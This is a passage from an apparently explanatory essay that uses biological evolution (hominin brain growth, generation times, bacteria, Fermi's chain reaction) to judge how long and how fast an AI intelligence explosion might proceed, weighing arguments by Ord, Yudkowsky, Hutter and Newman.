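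Oxygen also made new kinds of life possible. Cells that use oxygen can get roughly 15 times as much energy from sugar as cells that rely on fermentation, and nearly all animals need oxygen to live. The first animals appeared more than a billion years after the oxidation began.

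## What the comparison with evolution shows about duration

Evolution's long history is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion would be brief, and even weaker evidence that it would end in collapse, because the reasons evolution is slow are different from the reasons it has lasted. How brief an explosion seems also depends on whether we measure it in years, generations or the thinking time of fast minds. Human ancestry may provide some evidence of how quickly the returns to greater intelligence diminish, but researchers draw opposite conclusions from the biological record.

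### Five differences between evolution and AI research

| Point of comparison | Biological evolution | AI research | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Hours for bacteria, about 25 years for people | Seconds for a scaffold, months for a model, years for a chip factory | Speed |
| Size of step | Usually a tiny change to a working organism | Anything from a small fix to a complete redesign | Speed and lasting power |
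| Planning ahead | None | People plan, and AI systems increasingly do too | Speed and lasting power |
| Source of energy | Mostly sunlight | Electricity that someone has to pay for | Mainly lasting power |
| Storage of gains | DNA in many separate lineages, with copying errors | Exact files, but a few companies hold the best ones | Speed and lasting power |

Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he took the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, which lengthened the average generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons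 had emerged immediately and the average had stayed at 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, with plenty of uranium left, so the generation time affected how fast the reaction grew but not how it ended.

Large steps also speed up progress, but they can push growth past a sustainable level before anyone notices. Ord adds that bigger jumps between AI models would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones. In evolution, a harmful mutation usually affects only a few organisms, and the rest of the species carries on.

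Because evolution can't plan, it rarely reaches designs whose halfway stages are useless. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which works very well but has evolved only a handful of times. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and keep working through the useless stages. Planning can also make growth last longer, because people can ration a supply or order replacements before it runs out, which the reindeer on St Matthew Island could not do. But competing companies may all see a shortage coming and still expand.

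AI can use the same renewable energy as living things. Much of the world's electricity still comes from coal and gas, which are finite, but chips work equally well on solar power. Unlike plants, which get sunlight free, a data centre needs money from customers or investors.

Biological improvements spread slowly because they are stored in genes and can pass only through inheritance. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, which for people is almost 22,000 years. A company can put an improvement into every copy of its next AI model. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter expects that duplicating even software minds would be as cheap as copying data is today. But the most advanced AI depends on a few companies and chip factories, while life's genetic information is spread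 across millions of species and almost every habitat.

### Does evolution last because it is slow?

Fast evolution can continue for a very long time. Bacteria can evolve very quickly, and they have existed for more than three billion years, far longer than any animal. Large animals that breed slowly are often in more danger of extinction, because they may not adapt in time when their environment changes. This is evidence against the idea that evolution has lasted because it is slow, although bacteria also have enormous populations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

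Lenski's *E. coli* multiply much faster than the reindeer on St Matthew Island did, but they have lasted longer. The bacteria have survived since 1988 because researchers give them fresh glucose every day. The reindeer ate most of their slow-growing lichen, and their population crashed after about 20 years, although a severe winter contributed.

Life has also lasted because it doesn't depend on any one species. Suppose each species has an even chance of dying out in any million years. A single species then has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten million years. If there are a thousand such species and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 62%, even if no new species form. In reality, survivors split into new species and replace the losses. Rival AI companies provide less protection, because they buy chips from the same few factories and use similar methods,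 so one event could stop them all.

Changing environments also keep making new improvements possible in evolution. New kinds of chip and new uses for AI can do the same for AI research, but a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would have fewer of these new opportunities. That is a good reason to expect it to stall sooner than evolution, but not to expect it to collapse.

Premise 5 is therefore wrong about why evolution has lasted, but slow change does help when something else has to adapt to it. If oxygen had built up in the atmosphere a hundred times as fast, microbes would have had a hundredth as many generations in which to evolve defences against it. An intelligence explosion could similarly happen too fast for safety testing, laws or the construction of chip factories to keep up. The danger depends on how fast AI changes compared with whatever has to adapt to it.

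The premise also compares a single burst with the whole of evolution. The Cambrian explosion lasted for only about half a per cent of the history of life, and evolution continued afterwards. An intelligence explosion is more like the Cambrian explosion, and the equivalent of all of evolution would be the entire history of technology.

### The same burst on different clocks

The growth of the human brain is a standard example of fast evolution. *Messing with the mind* reports that braincase volume in hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) tripled from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres in roughly three million years. At 25 years per generation, that is about 120,000 generations.

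The fossils support these figures. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens and 3.19 million years, or 127,600 generations. The trend Gingerich fitted implies a 3.8-fold increase in brain size, or 3.4-fold when he grouped the fossils into 100,000-year periods. At the 3.8-fold rate, brain size doubled about every 1.7 million years and grew by an average of 0.001% per generation.

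A one-year AI burst with monthly generations has 12 of them. The period in which hominin brains tripled lasted three million times as long but had only 10,000 times as many generations.

| Number of generations | At 25 years each | At one month each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 years | 1 year |
| 120,000 | 3 million years | 10,000 years |

The number of generations doesn't measure how much each one improves on the last. A capability that triples in 12 rounds grows by an average of nearly 10% a round, about 10,000 times the average hominin rate per generation.

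Brain size hardly grew during most of the three million years. Gingerich found that it changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed roughly level until 0.7 million years ago and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The two growth phases add up to about 1.2 million years, although their boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years.

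He also estimated that brain size typically changed by about 1.5% from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-term average. Most of these changes cancelled each other out. If every one had been an increase, the whole rise would have taken about 90 generations, or 2,200 years. Real populations could hardly have sustained that pace, because selection would have used up much of the inherited variation in brain size.

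Researchers disagree about the pattern of growth. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, conclude that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead emphasises frequent periods without change, and argues that these are hard to explain if processes within species drove the growth. If there were separate bursts, each was much shorter than three million years.

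Hutter also considers how fast minds would experience time. He distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. If faster computers sped up software minds and their simulated world equally, the minds would notice no change, except that the world outside would seem to slow down.

Suppose, as in Solomonoff's series, that computing speed doubles every two years as measured by the minds running on the computers. Ten doublings take 20 years for those minds but just under four years for people outside. If the doublings could continue without limit, the minds would experience endless time within four of our years.

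Davidson and Houlden make a less extreme assumption, that AI researchers would think 30 times as fast as people. Each AI researcher would then do 30 years' worth of thinking in a one-year burst. But a three-month wait for new chips would be like seven and a half years to such a researcher, so physical delays would take up much more of its experience.

Whether thinking time or calendar time matters depends on the question. Thinking time helps determine how many ideas AI researchers can explore before the burst ends. Chips wear out in calendar time, and courts, voters and building crews work in it too. Hutter suggests that outsiders could at first record what fast minds did and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind as they watched. Replaying one year of activity at a thirtieth of its speed would take 30 years. A burst could therefore be long enough for an enormous amount of research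 but too short for people to respond.

Faster thinking doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence. If two chess programs always choose the same moves, the faster one plays no better unless it uses the time it saves. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms, though unlike later forecasters he doesn't estimate the returns to software research. He allows that a society of software minds on fixed resources could suddenly collapse, though the algorithms could survive.

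### What hominin history suggests about returns

Yudkowsky uses human ancestry to argue that each improvement in intelligence need not take far more work than the last. By his figures, evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained group, to *Homo erectus*, and roughly 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If returns to AI research held up in the same way, an explosion could continue for longer before it stalled.

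Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about the body's energy budget. The brain uses about 20% of the energy in a human body. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. But hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better-organised brains made additional brain tissue more valuable. He concedes that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

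He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with us, but only one species dominates through intelligence. This argument is less convincing, because the first species to get ahead may have eliminated its closest rivals. Neanderthals, who may have had larger brains than ours, died out about 40,000 years ago.

The main objection is that evolution selects for reproduction, so it favored intelligence only when intelligence helped with that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that chimpanzees' ancestors were under little pressure to become good at the things that later made people so successful. If selection for intelligence became much stronger in our own ancestors, rapid progress may reflect stronger selection rather than high returns. For example, if selection on brains was ten times as strong in the later period, the same improvement in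 half the time would have taken five times as much selection.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified, but says this leaves little room for steeply falling returns. Each mutation still had to be beneficial enough to spread. Natural selection also had limited time to build anything complicated, because a mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. Human brains do look broadly like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

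But a mutation spreads because it brings extra offspring, and their number can be out of proportion to the gain in intelligence. If people compete for mates by being slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny mental improvement may bring many more children. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this should lower our estimate of how much the same improvement would help an AI working on a scientific problem.

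Much of human success may also come from a single change, the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations through language, which let people achieve far more without better brains. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that passing on 1% of what one knows instead of nothing matters more than any later improvement, but replies that printing still made an enormous difference long after speech and writing. AI systems already learn from human writing, so they can't repeat the gain humans got from first accumulating knowledge, though they might gain again by copying skills directly.

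Brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence. *Messing with the mind* points out that hominin bodies grew as well as their brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of only about 430 millilitres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* stresses that the brain's organisation matters as well as its volume.

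We also know of only one case in which intelligence evolved, and we are its descendants. On planets where it never evolved, nobody exists to notice. Yudkowsky explains the resulting bias with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes far longer than that on average. The very few who succeed by trial and error spend about 50 minutes on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred, so their times are almost no evidence of how hard the locks were.

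This bias affects the final steps to human intelligence less than the earlier ones. Several extremely unlikely steps would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart, so a step that took only two or three million years was probably not one of them. But we are still judging from the one surviving lineage in which intelligence rose furthest. Lineages in which it levelled off, as it may have in *Homo floresiensis*, left nobody who could draw the opposite conclusion.

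Brain growth also ended without a collapse. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives our species a peak mean of 1,499 millilitres, in the late Stone Age. That is about 10% above the usual modern figure of 1,350, though the two figures come from different samples. Technology advanced enormously while brains shrank slightly.

### Why evolution's improvements to itself never ran away

The software engineer Steve Newman draws the opposite lesson in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Evolution can improve its own mechanisms, because mutation rates and ways of choosing mates also evolve. Fitter species tend to have larger populations, which produce more useful mutations. Yet these feedback loops haven't caused an endless biological explosion. Newman expects AI progress to follow an S-curve too, or a series of them.

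He illustrates weak feedback with a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing. If it spends $5 million on a process that is 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The savings help pay for further research, but too slowly for growth to accelerate. AI research would behave the same way if its returns were below 1.

However, evolution's feedback is much weaker than the kind researchers expect in AI. A higher mutation rate produces more harmful mutations as well as more useful ones, and it doesn't shorten a human generation. Lenski's bacteria with high mutation rates did improve faster, but they couldn't study their own genes and design better ones. An AI system that does AI research can work directly on the methods that will produce its successor. A reader of Newman's essay adds that much smarter humans never evolved, so evolution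 hasn't shown that intelligence has reached its limit.

Whether evolution avoided a runaway also depends on whether human technology counts as part of evolution. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years in the industrial era. Evolution produced the human brains that made this acceleration possible, but most of the acceleration came from inventions and shared knowledge rather than new genes.

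Newman argues more broadly that no self-reinforcing process on Earth has ever gone completely out of control, since the planet survives in its present form. This argument has the same bias as Yudkowsky's, because nobody would be around to report a process that had destroyed all intelligent life. We can learn from the record that many feedback loops stop by themselves, but not how often one would destroy its observers. Newman says AI might be the first exception.

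He wrote when AI did mainly routine programming, and he advised watching whether it took over more of AI research. It has since done so. This weakens his expectation that AI's contribution would be small in the near term, but not his argument that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If he is right, progress would stall, since none of the limits he lists would make capability fall.

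### When the comparison counts as evidence

People who argue from evolution to AI usually reason that AI development will share some property of evolution because the two are similar. The conclusion is only as strong as the similarity, which has to include whatever caused the property in evolution. Comparing generation times tells us something about AI because both processes improve in rounds, whether births or training runs, and only so many rounds can be completed in a year. The rule that fast processes burn out doesn't identify a cause we could look for in AI development, so evolution can at most illustrate it.

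Natural selection is a search process, as is AI research done by people and AI systems. The human brain is one of the things natural selection found, so it corresponds to a trained model. Civilisation, which resulted from having such brains, corresponds to the new products and discoveries that result from trained models. The Moon landings show what a civilisation with language and writing can do, but they are weak evidence about how hard it was to improve the brain.

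An intelligence explosion also depends on a feedback loop that hominin evolution largely lacked. AI systems help develop better AI systems, whereas early humans with better brains did not redesign their children's brains. We may therefore learn something from the hominin record about how returns change as minds improve, but not about what happens when better minds speed up the search for further improvements.

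Evolution is a single example, but it is enough to disprove the claims that self-improvement always runs away and that human-level intelligence can arise only if someone plans it. To predict how long an intelligence explosion would last, evolution would have to resemble AI development much more closely. Kurzweil's claim that biology and technology lie on one accelerating curve would justify a direct comparison, but it depends on selective lists of milestones.

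Direct measurements of AI, where they exist, should count for more than the comparison with evolution, even when they are imprecise. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to efficiency research is consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress, and we can't learn which to expect from fossil brains.
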